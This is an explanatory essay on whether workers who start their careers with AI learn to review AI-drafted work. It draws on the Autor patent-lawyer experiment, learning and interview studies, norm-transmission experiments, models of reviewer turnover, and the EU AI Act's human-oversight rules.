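MIT economist David Autor and six Google researchers ran the most direct test of review skill, a three-month experiment with patent lawyers. A patent lawyer turns an inventor's notes into a document whose claims define what the patent protects. A misplaced word such as "essential" can narrow that protection, and juniors usually need years of supervised practice to avoid such mistakes.

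*Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과* (Park, 2026), a post on a Korean forum for AI developers, describes an experiment with 133 lawyers from eleven American law firms. The researchers randomly chose 90 of them to receive an AI drafting tool from Google, while the other 43 worked without one. After about 10 days, and again after about 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent for an imaginary invention, and those with the tool could use it. At the end, everyone also reviewed, without AI, a draft patent that AI had generated and that contained many errors of substance and style. Two lawyers from a separate firm scored each piece of work without knowing who had been given the tool.

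| Task | Lawyers with the tool, compared with lawyers without it |
|---|---|
| Drafting with AI, after 10 days | 0.34 standard deviations better |
| Drafting with AI, after 90 days | 0.38 standard deviations better |
| Reviewing without AI, seven or more years' experience | 0.45 standard deviations better |
| Reviewing without AI, less than seven years' experience | No better on average |

Junior lawyers gained more than senior lawyers in drafting with AI, but only the senior lawyers gained in unaided review. Autor calls AI "a performance equalizer, but a skill-disequalizer" in Lichtenberg (2026), *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*. He thinks only lawyers who already had a sound mental model of the work could use AI to improve their own skill.

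The review task closely resembles the bank manager's review of an AI-drafted memo. But it measures skill at checking much better than inclination to check, because the lawyers knew they were supposed to correct the draft.

On average, junior lawyers who had used AI for three months reviewed about as well as those who hadn't, so the result doesn't show that AI made juniors worse. Google Research's *Does better work always mean better workers?*, a summary by Autor and his co-author Tanya Rodchenko, adds that juniors who had used AI had more strong scores and more low scores than those who hadn't.

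But only 24 juniors completed the review task, and just 7 had worked without AI. If their scores vary about as much as those in the whole sample, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is roughly 0.9 standard deviations in either direction. The experiment might therefore have shown no average difference even if the juniors had gained, or lost, as much as the seniors gained. The finding of a wider spread is based on the same few people.

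We have no score for how well these juniors reviewed at the start, so we can't tell whether the seven in the comparison group happened to be unusually good. The registered plan, *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers* (Autor, 2025), had the lawyers critique and correct drafts in both rounds, but Park lists such a task only in the second.

The juniors had not all started their careers with AI either. A lawyer who started in 2019 counted as a junior, though she had worked for more than three years before ChatGPT came out. Practice may also explain part of the difference between the groups. According to Park, the researchers consider the review task similar to the judgment work that senior lawyers normally do without AI. If seniors spent those three months reviewing while juniors drafted, the seniors had more chances to apply what they learned from the tool.

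Lichtenberg reports that Google ran and paid for the study, and that the firms draft patents for Google. That is a reason for caution about the favorable results, but less so about the finding that juniors did not improve. About two thirds of each group completed the review task, so uneven dropout is not an obvious explanation. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, rightly notes that three months is too short to establish effects on a career.

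### Learning something new with AI

Other experiments give people something unfamiliar to learn, which is closer to a trainee's situation. In *How AI impacts skill formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers learn a new programming library in a 35-minute task, some with a chat assistant based on GPT-4o. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Riva and colleagues, those who had used the assistant averaged about 50%, and those who hadn't averaged 67%. A typical developer who learned without AI therefore scored higher than roughly three quarters of those who learned with it.

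Developers who asked the assistant about concepts, or asked it to explain its code, tended to do better on the quiz. Engineer's Codex's *AI Analysis*, a blog post about the experiment, reports that developers who typed out the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it took longer but didn't clearly score higher. Similarly, copying out a memo by hand would presumably teach a trainee no more about the furniture maker's earnings than pasting it would.

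The developers chose how to use the assistant, so those who asked for explanations may have been the more curious ones. An experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students, also described by Riva and colleagues, avoids this problem because the researchers varied the tool. Students with unrestricted access to a GPT-4 tutor got 48% better grades in mathematics practice, but 17% worse grades than the comparison group in an exam without the tutor. A version that gave hints instead of solutions largely prevented the loss.

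AI can also help people learn. Riva and colleagues describe an experiment by Contractor and Reyes in which undergraduates studied an unfamiliar topic and wrote an essay about it. Those who had an ordinary AI tool scored 0.27 standard deviations higher on later tests taken without it, and the gain was still there a week later. The gain was larger for students who had used AI to explain ideas than for those who had it write for them.

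Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports a similar result from an experiment at the University of Minnesota, where upper-level law students used AI in the early stages of a project and then had to continue without it. In the American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?*, Minnesota law professor Daniel Schwarcz says that students who used AI early did better later, even after losing access, which surprised the researchers. He also discusses the risks of using AI for revision. The students already had some legal training, so they may have resembled Autor's senior lawyers more than complete beginners.

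The formation view's second premise was that people learn to find errors mainly by doing the work without help. These experiments suggest that this is too strong. A trainee may learn faster by asking the AI why the sale of a warehouse shouldn't count as ordinary earnings than by puzzling over the accounts alone, but may learn very little by asking it for a finished memo. However, employers pay for the memo, and a trainee who asks for explanations takes longer to produce one.

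None of these learning experiments tested people more than about a week after they used AI. They also tested knowledge of a subject, which is necessary for review but not the same as the ability to review.

### Using AI where the result can be checked

The adaptation view's best evidence that newcomers are inclined to check AI is a rule that thirteen interns and junior developers in Brazil described to Bastos and Ribeiro, which was to use AI mainly where they could check the result. One engineer with a year's experience used AI only for things she already knew how to do, because otherwise she couldn't judge the answer. A back-end developer said he wouldn't blindly trust AI to configure cloud servers if he didn't know how to do it himself.

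Their rule is to do unfamiliar work by hand until they understand it, and only then give it to AI. This should help them learn, if they really follow it. Their defenses against AI's mistakes included reviewing everything before accepting it, asking for explanations and practicing without AI. Experience did not seem to determine who had these defenses, since an intern of four months was as strict as the engineer with a year in her job.

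But following the rule requires some freedom to choose. Three of the thirteen worked under deadlines set on the assumption that they would use AI. One of them was the developer whose client found the error in a business rule, though one case can't establish that the deadlines were to blame. Still, a newcomer who would rather do a task by hand may not have time, and a manager has even less choice. If forty AI-drafted memos arrive in a day, she can't decline the ones about industries she doesn't understand.

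The newcomers' accounts of themselves are also open to doubt. Nearly all of them agreed that AI makes people dependent but denied that it had happened to them. One called his colleagues hostages to their prompts but said he used AI to learn. Two were more candid. One feared being lost in complex situations, and the other said that having to give up Claude and use only ChatGPT would "wreck" him.

If people misjudge how much they depend on AI, they may also misjudge how carefully they check it. The researchers found most of the interviewees through personal contacts or LinkedIn, and juniors who agreed to talk about AI may be more thoughtful about it than others. The interviews show that some newcomers consider checking a normal part of using AI, but not how many errors they let through.

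People's inclination to check AI may also depend on whether they have to ask for its help. Catrinescu describes an experiment in which participants could suspend judgment instead of giving an answer. They did so 35% of the time without AI but only 1% of the time when AI advice appeared automatically, although the researchers had chosen questions on which the advice was almost always wrong. Paying people for accuracy made them more cautious, but they still suspended judgment far less often than people without AI.

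The researchers concluded that AI had changed people's willingness to use their own judgment, not their capacity for it. Willingness would be easier for a bank to restore, but only in people who already have the capacity. Someone who starts a career with unrequested advice that is usually right has little reason to be unsure and few chances to find out what he would have thought by himself.

### When AI takes over the first steps

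Researchers in other interview studies worry more about what juniors no longer do. Yu and Moon (2026), in *Who Will Become the Next Senior?*, interviewed eight South Koreans about to enter software engineering and six engineers with at least six years of experience. They conclude that senior engineers working with AI now do small tasks, such as minor bug fixes, that used to go to beginners, so juniors lose the struggle with problems that once taught them the job.

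Yu and Moon draw on Manu Kapur's educational research, which found that learners who first fail at an unfamiliar problem often understand it better afterwards than learners who get the explanation first. Someone who spends an afternoon trying and failing to reconcile a company's profit with its cash may discover the warehouse sale, and will probably look for one the next time. A beginner whose AI reconciles the figures in a minute doesn't go through that search.

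In their account, individual laziness only partly explains this. Students also adopt AI because everyone else in the class has, which makes it hard for one student to hold back. Seniors and juniors see the situation differently, so neither side corrects it. The eight juniors had studied both before and after ChatGPT appeared, but none had yet entered the workforce, so they could speak mainly about university.

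Abou Khamis, Assal and Matrawy (2026), in *Unanticipated Effects of Generative AI on Expertise Pathways and Performance Perception*, found much the same among 14 system administrators and other IT professionals in Canada. People in these jobs traditionally learned by fixing routine faults and sometimes causing them. Now AI often supplies the fix and they evaluate it. Some participants had noticed interns who seemed not to understand basic concepts.

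These professionals had 2 to 15 years of experience, and several were quite suspicious of AI. One said he always assumed it was wrong about anything critical. But their remarks about interns are secondhand, and experienced people complained about interns before AI too.

The administrators' comments about speed are more troubling for the review norm. One reported that some projects now took two weeks instead of two months. Their employers saw the faster output but not the hours spent testing and correcting it. A newcomer in such a workplace may conclude that checking is something slow people do, much as the auditors in Brazel's experiments seem to have learned not to follow up warning signs.

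*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) followed 20 professionals as they worked with AI. Experts more often broke a task into parts, steered the AI and reviewed its work critically, while novices more often delegated the task, pasted in the result and checked it only superficially. The ways of working that preserved people's understanding also tended to leave more of the task unfinished.

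Juniors can miss the important step without AI, as they did in the partitioned groups at Anthony's investment bank. *Who learns to think like a lawyer* (Cline, 2026) describes how the step normally works in law. A junior drafts a memorandum, a senior marks it up, and the junior revises it. If AI writes the first draft, the senior mostly corrects the AI's mistakes rather than the junior's. The senior can still ask the junior to find the problems first, but that takes time from both of them.

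Another recent study, by Feng, Yun and Wang and cited by Yu and Moon, found that junior developers already in industry swung between relying on AI too much and cautiously avoiding it. Company policy influenced them more than personal preference did, as the incentives view would predict. It is therefore risky to treat what juniors do at one employer as a settled trait of their generation.

### What junior consultants proposed

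In *Don't Expect Juniors to Teach Senior Professionals to Use Generative AI* (2024), Katherine Kellogg and colleagues doubted that junior staff could teach generative AI to their seniors, as people who grow up with a technology often do. In July and August 2023 they interviewed 78 junior consultants at Boston Consulting Group who had just used GPT-4 in an experiment on solving business problems. They then examined the consultants' ideas for managing the risks of generative AI.

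The juniors mostly wanted to change what people do on a particular project. Kellogg and colleagues argued that AI experts would focus more on the system's design and on decisions by the companies that deploy and supply it. They also thought the juniors' proposals reflected a shallow understanding of what the technology could do. At a bank, the juniors' solution would be for an analyst and manager to agree on which parts of a memo to check, while the experts would want software that links every figure to the company's accounts, so that anyone can see where the earnings came from.

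The juniors' answer on human review is less naive than it sounds, because they at least assumed that people should take responsibility for the output. But requiring somebody to check does little good if the software makes the warehouse sale hard to find.

The study is now more than three years old, and its participants had little experience with GPT-4, which had come out only that March. Nearly all of them must have belonged to the pre-AI cohort. Juniors today have used such models for years and probably know their faults better, so juniors' ignorance is now a weaker reason for better system design. But the overall case for it has become stronger, because AI systems increasingly carry out long tasks with many steps, and it is less realistic to rely on a person to check each step.

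### A beginner's gap or a lasting one

To predict how AI-native managers will review, we need to separate the effect of starting with AI from ordinary inexperience. For example, suppose pre-AI managers with 15 years' experience find 70 of 100 planted errors, while AI-native juniors with three years' experience find 40. The gap of 30 points looks alarming. But if juniors with three years' experience found 45 in 2019, then

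30 = (70 − 45) + (45 − 40)

Inexperience accounts for 25 points, and the other 5 come from the AI-native cohort's different start and anything else that changed after 2019. Most of the novice-expert comparisons above mix these two parts. The experiments that randomly assign AI don't have this problem, but they cover only the first hours or months.

Even the 5 points might not be an imprint. People who start with AI might learn to review more slowly and still catch up. Catrinescu's model, which has no sensitive period, gives a benchmark for such a late start. Once two groups delegate the same share of their work to AI, the gap between them after t years is

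gap(t) = gap(0) × e^(−κt)

If κ, the speed of learning and forgetting, is again 0.2, a 20-point gap shrinks to about 7 points after five years and 3 points after ten. If the gap were still 15 points after ten years of the same work under the same rules, early experience would be a much better explanation.

The best people to compare would have started work in the same year, some with AI and some without. They would be about the same age and live through the same events, which would make it much easier to separate the effects of age, period and cohort. Such people exist because, as Abou Khamis and colleagues report, privacy or security rules keep some teams from using AI while others in the same organization use it freely. One of the junior developers in Brazil had a team leader who disliked AI and taught him by hand.

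A bank could compare trainees from teams that restricted AI with trainees from teams that didn't, once both had the same tools, if the trainees hadn't chosen their teams because of the restriction. Randomly assigning some trainees to a first year without AI would be better still, much as the patent experiment randomly assigned access for three months. The researchers let the comparison group use the tool after the trial, so following those lawyers for ten years would show the effect of a three-month delay but little about a career that began with AI.

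The study would need to test both skill and inclination, and it would have to be large. If each person reviewed one memo, detecting a remaining difference of 7 points would take about 800 people in each group, twice as many as for 10 points.

Even if a gap between average members of the two cohorts lasted, we couldn't infer from it how their managers compare, because banks don't promote the average trainee. The junior patent lawyers' scores varied more when they used AI, and if that result holds up, some AI-native juniors will become very good reviewers. A bank that promoted them might notice no decline. But AI also made juniors' drafts look more like their seniors', so a bank that judges trainees by their finished memos will find it harder to tell who can review. It would have to test trainees without AI, or watch what they do with a memo that is wrong.

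The first members of the AI-native cohort started work in 2023 and will have ten years of experience in 2033. Before then, a study can show whether a gap is closing, but it can hardly show whether the gap will last for a career. For even the first kind of evidence to exist by the early 2030s, employers would need to record now which trainees work with AI, what they use it for and who decided that they should.

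## How a norm of review passes from one group of managers to the next

The youngest members of the pre-AI cohort will retire in the late 2060s. Human review can outlast them only if newcomers adopt it, either from the people they work with or from rules that remain after those people leave. Since 1961, psychologists have studied the first route in small groups whose members they replaced one at a time.

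### Groups that replace their members

In *The Perpetuation of an Arbitrary Tradition through Several Generations of a Laboratory Microculture* (1961), Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell asked people in a dark room how far a point of light moved. The light stayed still but seemed to drift in the dark, so people could rely only on their own impression and what the others said. Without interference, they settled on about 4 inches. Jacobs and Campbell planted confederates who said 15 or 16 inches, then replaced them one by one with people unaware of the plan, and kept replacing members after the last confederate left.

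The newcomers conformed at first, and the exaggeration survived several replacements after the last confederate had left. But each newcomer guessed a little lower than the people he had learned from, so the groups' guesses drifted back towards 4 inches. The false norm did not last even in the strongest version, which began with three confederates in a group of four.

MacNeil and Sherif, in *Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness*, suspected that this norm had been too strange, because it was far from what people saw and allowed almost no variation. They repeated the experiment with a planted range 7 inches wide. Each member of a four-person group made 30 estimates per round, and one member was replaced after every round. The confederates' estimates centered on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The table shows how many of a group's estimates still fell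 within the planted range once all the confederates had left.

| Round without confederates | Planted range of 9 to 15 inches | Planted range of 15 to 21 inches |
|---|---|---|
| First | 91% | 63% |
| Fourth | 72% | 5% |
| Eighth | 27% | 2% |

By the fourth of these rounds, none of the participants had ever sat with a confederate. The moderate norm was still largely intact, so the participants must have been passing it on themselves. The extreme norm had almost disappeared. The percentages are rough because there were only two groups of each kind, all high-school boys, but the gap between 72% and 5% is hard to attribute to chance.

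MacNeil and Sherif also describe an experiment by Weick and Gilfillan (1971) that comes closer to office work. Three players each named a number, without talking, and tried to make the three numbers add up to a target. The experimenters taught the first players either an easy procedure or a complicated one, then replaced one player at a time for eleven generations. Groups that started with a complicated procedure had switched to an easier one by the fourth generation. Groups that started with an easy procedure kept it to the end, although other procedures would have been just as easy.

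For a review norm, the equivalent of the 4 inches is what a newcomer would do with forty AI-drafted memos and nobody to copy. He would probably skim them. Reading every line of every memo is far from skimming, so by analogy that norm should decay quickly. A norm of opening the company's accounts and checking the earnings figure takes less work and has a better chance of lasting, and a manager who followed it would still catch the warehouse sale.

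The comparison is imperfect because a loan memo, unlike the light, has a correct answer. But a newcomer can learn from that answer only if he finds out what it is. If a bad loan takes three years to go wrong, he gets little more correction in those years than the people in the dark room did.

### Giving the norm an office

Lynne Zucker used the same light in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence* (1977), but changed what participants believed about the situation. Some thought they were simply making estimates alongside another person. Others heard that they were part of an organization, and a third group also heard that the other person held the office of "Light Operator" in it. Participants received no reward for agreeing and no penalty for disagreeing.

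The more the situation resembled an organization with offices, the more faithfully people passed on the planted estimate. They also kept to it better later and were less willing to give it up when someone tried to change it. Zucker's later review, *Institutional Theories of Organization* (1987), makes the strong general claim that practices that people see as part of the organization pass easily to newcomers and last a long time without anyone having to justify them again.

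A plausible reason is that a person's estimate is an opinion, while an officeholder's estimate looks like the way the job is done. If a junior sees his manager open the accounts behind a memo, he may think she is just fussy. If the bank calls her the second reader, and her predecessor did the same, he is more likely to think that second readers open accounts. In the laboratory, however, following the norm only meant repeating a number, which took no effort. A title may not be enough to get people to spend half an hour on a balance sheet.

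Zucker argues that sanctions tend to weaken a taken-for-granted practice because they show people that there is an attractive alternative. This is a difficulty for the incentives view, since a bank that starts fining managers for unread memos shows everyone that some managers don't read them. But where most managers have already stopped reading memos, the practice is no longer taken for granted, and the bank risks little by using rewards and penalties.

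Newcomers who resemble their seniors seem to need less formal teaching. Zucker describes research by Pamela Tolbert which found that the more of a law firm's recruits came from the same law schools as its older associates, the less the firm relied on scheduled reviews, training programs and feedback on progress towards partnership. These recruits presumably arrived knowing much of what was expected. A trainee who has written with AI since his first year at university does not share the expectations of a manager who started in 2004, so a bank that has always let juniors learn its review norm by watching may now have to teach it.

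### What turnover does to a culture

J. Richard Harrison and Glenn Carroll used a computer model to extend the question from small groups to whole organizations in *Keeping the Faith* (1991). The approach has three components, according to Stanford GSB's description of their later book: hiring, socialization and turnover. A firm hires people who fit its culture to varying degrees, their colleagues draw them closer to that culture, and eventually they leave.

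In such a model, a firm with many departures can keep a strong culture if the people who fit worst are the most likely to leave and their replacements quickly learn the firm's ways. A bank could maintain its review norm in this way if the managers it loses are mainly the careless ones.

Carroll and Harrison ran a further simulation in *The dynamics of cultural influence networks*, in which every member influenced every other and culturally similar people influenced each other more. They found that influence within cohorts promoted stability as turnover rose. But a stable culture isn't necessarily a careful one, since trainees who mostly copy each other may hold on to a habit of skimming as firmly as they would a habit of checking.

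Simulations like these show what follows from assumptions about people, but they can't test whether those assumptions hold in a bank. They help identify which quantities matter most, and even a much simpler calculation shows a good deal.

### A worked illustration

All the numbers in this example are invented. Let H be the share of a bank's managers who really review AI-drafted memos. Each year a share d of the managers leave and newcomers replace them. Among the reviewers who stay, a share f lose the habit. Newcomers end up working with a reviewer in proportion to how many there are, and p is the chance that a newcomer who does so takes up the habit. Then

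next year's H = H × [(1 − d)(1 − f) + dp]

The first part in the brackets covers reviewers who stay and keep reviewing, and the second covers newcomers who learn from them. With d = 0.08, f = 0.04 and p = 0.5, the brackets come to 0.9232, so the bank loses nearly 8% of its reviewers a year, and H halves in about 8.7 years. If 80% of the managers review in 2026, only 36% do in 2036. Changing one number at a time gives:

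| Change | Time for H to halve |
|---|---|
| None | 8.7 years |
| Nobody who stays loses the habit (f = 0) | 17 years |
| Every newcomer who works with a reviewer learns (p = 1) | 18.5 years |
| No newcomer learns (p = 0) | 5.6 years |
| Twice as many managers leave (d = 0.16) | 5.7 years |

With p at one half, a bank that replaces 8% of its managers loses 4% of its reviewers, the same share it loses to fading. A bank that attends only to the next generation, or only gives its present managers refresher courses, is therefore dealing with half of the problem.

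Turnover is harmful only because newcomers learn imperfectly. If p were 1 and f were 0, H would stay the same no matter how many people left. Because f is above zero, H would still decline even if newcomers were taught perfectly, but more slowly.

What stops the decline is a source of reviewers that doesn't depend on the existing ones. Suppose training also converts 5% of the non-reviewers each year:

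next year's H = 0.9232 × H + 0.05 × (1 − H)

H now settles near 39%, where the bank loses about 3 reviewers for every 100 managers each year and training adds about 3. Without fading, it would settle near 56%. The level where H settles depends on the yearly flows and not on its starting point, so in either case H would fall substantially at a bank that began at 80% and rise at one that began at 10%.

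The example treats f as constant, but the doctors who moved to a new region adjusted mostly within the first year. It also treats p as constant. A newcomer surrounded by reviewers probably learns more readily than one who knows a single reviewer among ten colleagues who skim. In that case p would fall along with H, and the norm would decline faster towards the end than it does in the example.

### Who the newcomers learn from

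In practice, employers decide who works with whom, whereas the illustration leaves it to chance whether a newcomer meets a reviewer. AI may change employers' decisions, and *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2026) presents an economic model of this. The model concerns tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people can't fully write down and so pass on mainly by working together. One of Ide's examples, from investment banking, is the ability to spot anomalies that standard procedures might overlook, which is very close to review skill.

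People in the model live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. An expert needs N routine tasks done to produce anything. Machines do I of them, and novices do the rest, so each working expert hires N − I novices. A novice who works for an expert becomes exactly as skilled as that expert. There are as many novices as experts and every novice finds a job, which means that

(N − I) × (share of experts who take novices) = 1

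Suppose there are 100 experts and 100 novices, and each working expert needs four novices. The best 25 experts then train all 100 novices, because less skilled experts can't make a profit at the going wage. Now suppose AI takes over half of the novices' tasks, so that each expert needs only two. The best 25 experts keep 50 novices, and the next 25, who can now make a profit, hire the other 50. Every novice still has a job, and output has gone up. But half of the novices now learn from less skilled experts, and they will be less skilled themselves when they teach others in the next period.

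Ide's main result is that automating entry-level work in this way raises output immediately but can reduce later growth, and even the total welfare of present and future generations. Novices would pay to keep their places with the best experts, but they have no money and can't borrow against skills that no lender could seize. Once their wage has fallen to zero, they can offer only their labor, which AI has made less valuable. The experts therefore automate without fully accounting for the lost training.

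AI could also have the opposite effect. If it saves experts supervision time, each can run more projects. An expert who needs two novices per project instead of four, but runs three projects instead of one, will teach six people instead of four, and good practice will spread faster. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI better fits a loss of places for novices, perhaps because the tools don't yet save enough time or because one person can oversee only so much.

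The model is about skill, and real novices don't copy their mentors perfectly. But the same reasoning applies to the inclination to review, and it suggests an addition to the worked illustration. If the bank places every newcomer with a reviewer instead of leaving it to chance, the equation becomes

next year's H = H × (1 − d)(1 − f) + dp

With the original numbers, H now settles at about 34% without any extra training, instead of shrinking towards zero. If p rises to 0.8, it settles at about 55%. The bank could manage the placements even at the lower level, since 34 reviewers would have to take on only 8 newcomers a year. If the bank ignores placement, AI could lower H, because the careful managers may be the ones who no longer need juniors to prepare their memos.

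### Fewer juniors to teach

A norm also needs people to pass it on to. Ide cites five studies from 2024 to 2026 that compare age groups across occupations, and reports that junior workers have fared worse where AI can do more of the work. The best known, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025), uses American payroll records. Its first version, from August 2025, estimated a 13% relative fall in employment for people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2025) found that junior employment fell at firms that adopted generative AI, relative to firms that didn't, mostly because the adopters hired fewer people.

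Economists disagree about how much of this AI has caused. American interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT came out, and technology companies had hired far more people than usual during the pandemic. Junior programmers might have had a bad few years even without AI. The Budget Lab at Yale reported in October 2025 that it had found no discernible disruption to the American labor market as a whole since ChatGPT's release.

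These findings can all be true, since people in their early twenties in a few occupations are a small part of the workforce. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also accounted for shocks that hit a whole firm, which addresses the simplest version of the interest-rate explanation but not the possibility that firms cut junior jobs first whenever money is tight. The AI explanation is more convincing for some exposed occupations than for the labor market as a whole.

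How long the shortage lasts depends partly on its cause. If junior hiring fell because interest rates rose, it can recover when they come down, but jobs lost to AI are less likely to return. Ide notes that the evidence doesn't yet show where the affected juniors went, but cites press reports that some graduates may be joining smaller, mid-tier firms that used to struggle to attract them. The model describes this kind of move, though a small firm whose owner reads everything might teach review better than a famous one.

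### Rules that outlast the people who follow them

MacNeil and Sherif give examples of a custom that faded and one that lasted. Before the Second World War, American enlisted men addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"). Old soldiers taught this to the first draftees with some success, but after a year of war only a few of the old-timers still did it. English spelling, which is at least as awkward, has survived for centuries.

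Zucker's account of routines suggests why. A routine becomes harder to dislodge if people have written it down, it has a long history, and other tasks depend on it. Dictionaries and schoolbooks depend on standard spelling, but nothing in the Army depended on the third person. A second-signature rule for loans can have the same advantages as spelling. If the payment system requires two names to release the money, the rule will survive however many managers retire.

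But the payment system checks only for the names. In a 1977 article summarized by Talking About Organizations, a podcast on management research, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organizations often adopt rules because outsiders expect them to. They then protect their daily work by keeping up the ritual while inspecting the work itself less closely. Zucker mentions that schools share a grading system but have much less settled methods of teaching. In a bank, all managers could likewise sign while each decides privately how much to read.

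The reason for adopting a rule may give some warning that its purpose will be lost. In research by Tolbert and Zucker, the size of an American city and its share of foreign-born residents predicted whether it adopted civil service reform between 1885 and 1914, but not between 1915 and 1934. The later cities seem to have adopted it because a proper city was expected to have it. Managers who require a second reader after their bank loses money on an unread memo know what the reader is for, but those who copy the rule from a competitor may copy only the form.

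A second signature can even weaken the first. Suppose one reader working alone catches 50% of errors. Two equally careful and independent readers would catch 75%. But if each relaxes because the other is there, and catches only 30%, together they catch

1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 51%

If the second reader signs only because the first has signed, the bank pays for two readings but gets only the first reader's 30%.

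A rule can require more than a reviewer's signature, as audit standards do. For audits of listed American companies, a reviewer from outside the audit team must evaluate the team's significant judgments and approve the report before the client may use it. The working papers must also let an experienced auditor with no connection to the job see what the team did, who did it, who reviewed it and when. An inspector can therefore reconstruct the review years later. This makes it riskier to sign without reviewing, though it can also tempt reviewers to focus on the paperwork instead of reviewing carefully.

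Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of their tendency to rely on it too much, and override or stop it. Article 26 requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For remote biometric identification, such as matching faces from a camera to a watch list, Article 14 generally requires two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it.

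These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May 2026 EU negotiators agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. The Act's list of high-risk uses covers the creditworthiness of individuals, not companies, so it would probably not include the AI that drafted the furniture maker's memo. Where the Act applies, it ensures that reviewers have authority and some of the conditions for skill, but not that they have the time or inclination to review.

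A rule is therefore most likely to preserve real review if complying with it requires doing the work. A bank could require the second reader to calculate the company's recurring earnings from the accounts and enter her figure before the system shows her the AI's. If the AI counted the warehouse sale and she didn't, the two numbers will differ. She could still copy a figure from somewhere, so someone has to check a sample of entries against the accounts. She also needs enough time and training to do the calculation. The step should be short, since newcomers in the laboratory abandoned complicated procedures first.

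### What employers can do now

Juniors learn more from corrections if they hear the reasons. A manager may find that the earnings figure in a junior's memo includes a one-time warehouse sale. She can change the figure herself in a minute, but he will learn only that it was wrong. If she sends the memo back and asks which part of the earnings will recur next year, he has to find the sale himself and sees that she opened the accounts, so he picks up both the skill of checking and the inclination to do it.

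The best evidence for this concerns feedback in general. Ide describes a study by Emanuel and colleagues (2026) that used office closures and later return-to-office orders at a large American company to compare engineers who sat near experienced colleagues with those who didn't. Younger engineers who sat near experienced colleagues received more feedback, later wrote better code, and were more likely to leave for better jobs at other companies. Because the engineers didn't choose the closures or orders, their own preferences are less likely to explain these differences. But the study didn't compare explained corrections with unexplained ones. Employers that lose the people they have trained may also conclude that the teaching doesn't pay.

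The evidence for unaided practice, from the developers who still coded by hand and the Polish endoscopists, is more mixed, and such practice probably needs feedback to be worth the time. A trainee could analyse one company a week from its accounts alone, then compare the result with the AI's memo and explain every difference to their manager. Nobody has tested this routine in a bank. A bank with thirty trainees could easily do so by starting a randomly chosen half six months before the others and, before the others start, giving all thirty the same memos with planted errors to review.

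Employers also teach through what they ask about. Girdharry's *The Class of ChatGPT* reports on more than 140 interviews with students at Babson College, an American business school. She and a colleague met the students once a semester from their first year to their graduation in 2026. The students were cautious with AI in class and pragmatic with it in internships. Girdharry concludes that the norms of their internship managers, including how those managers evaluated AI output, shaped the students' habits. The evidence is self-reported and comes from a single college, but it fits how quickly doctors adopted their new colleagues' ways.

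One student interned at a large e-commerce company whose performance review form included a question on whether interns were "very advanced in using AI". Girdharry advises employers to make their expectations explicit, to evaluate how people worked as well as what they produced, and to reward judgment, but she offers no test of this advice. A bank could follow it by adding a question to its own review form about which AI drafts the trainee sent back that quarter and what was wrong with them. A trainee who expects that question has a reason to look for faults in the drafts, and a manager needs to know the memos herself to assess the answer.
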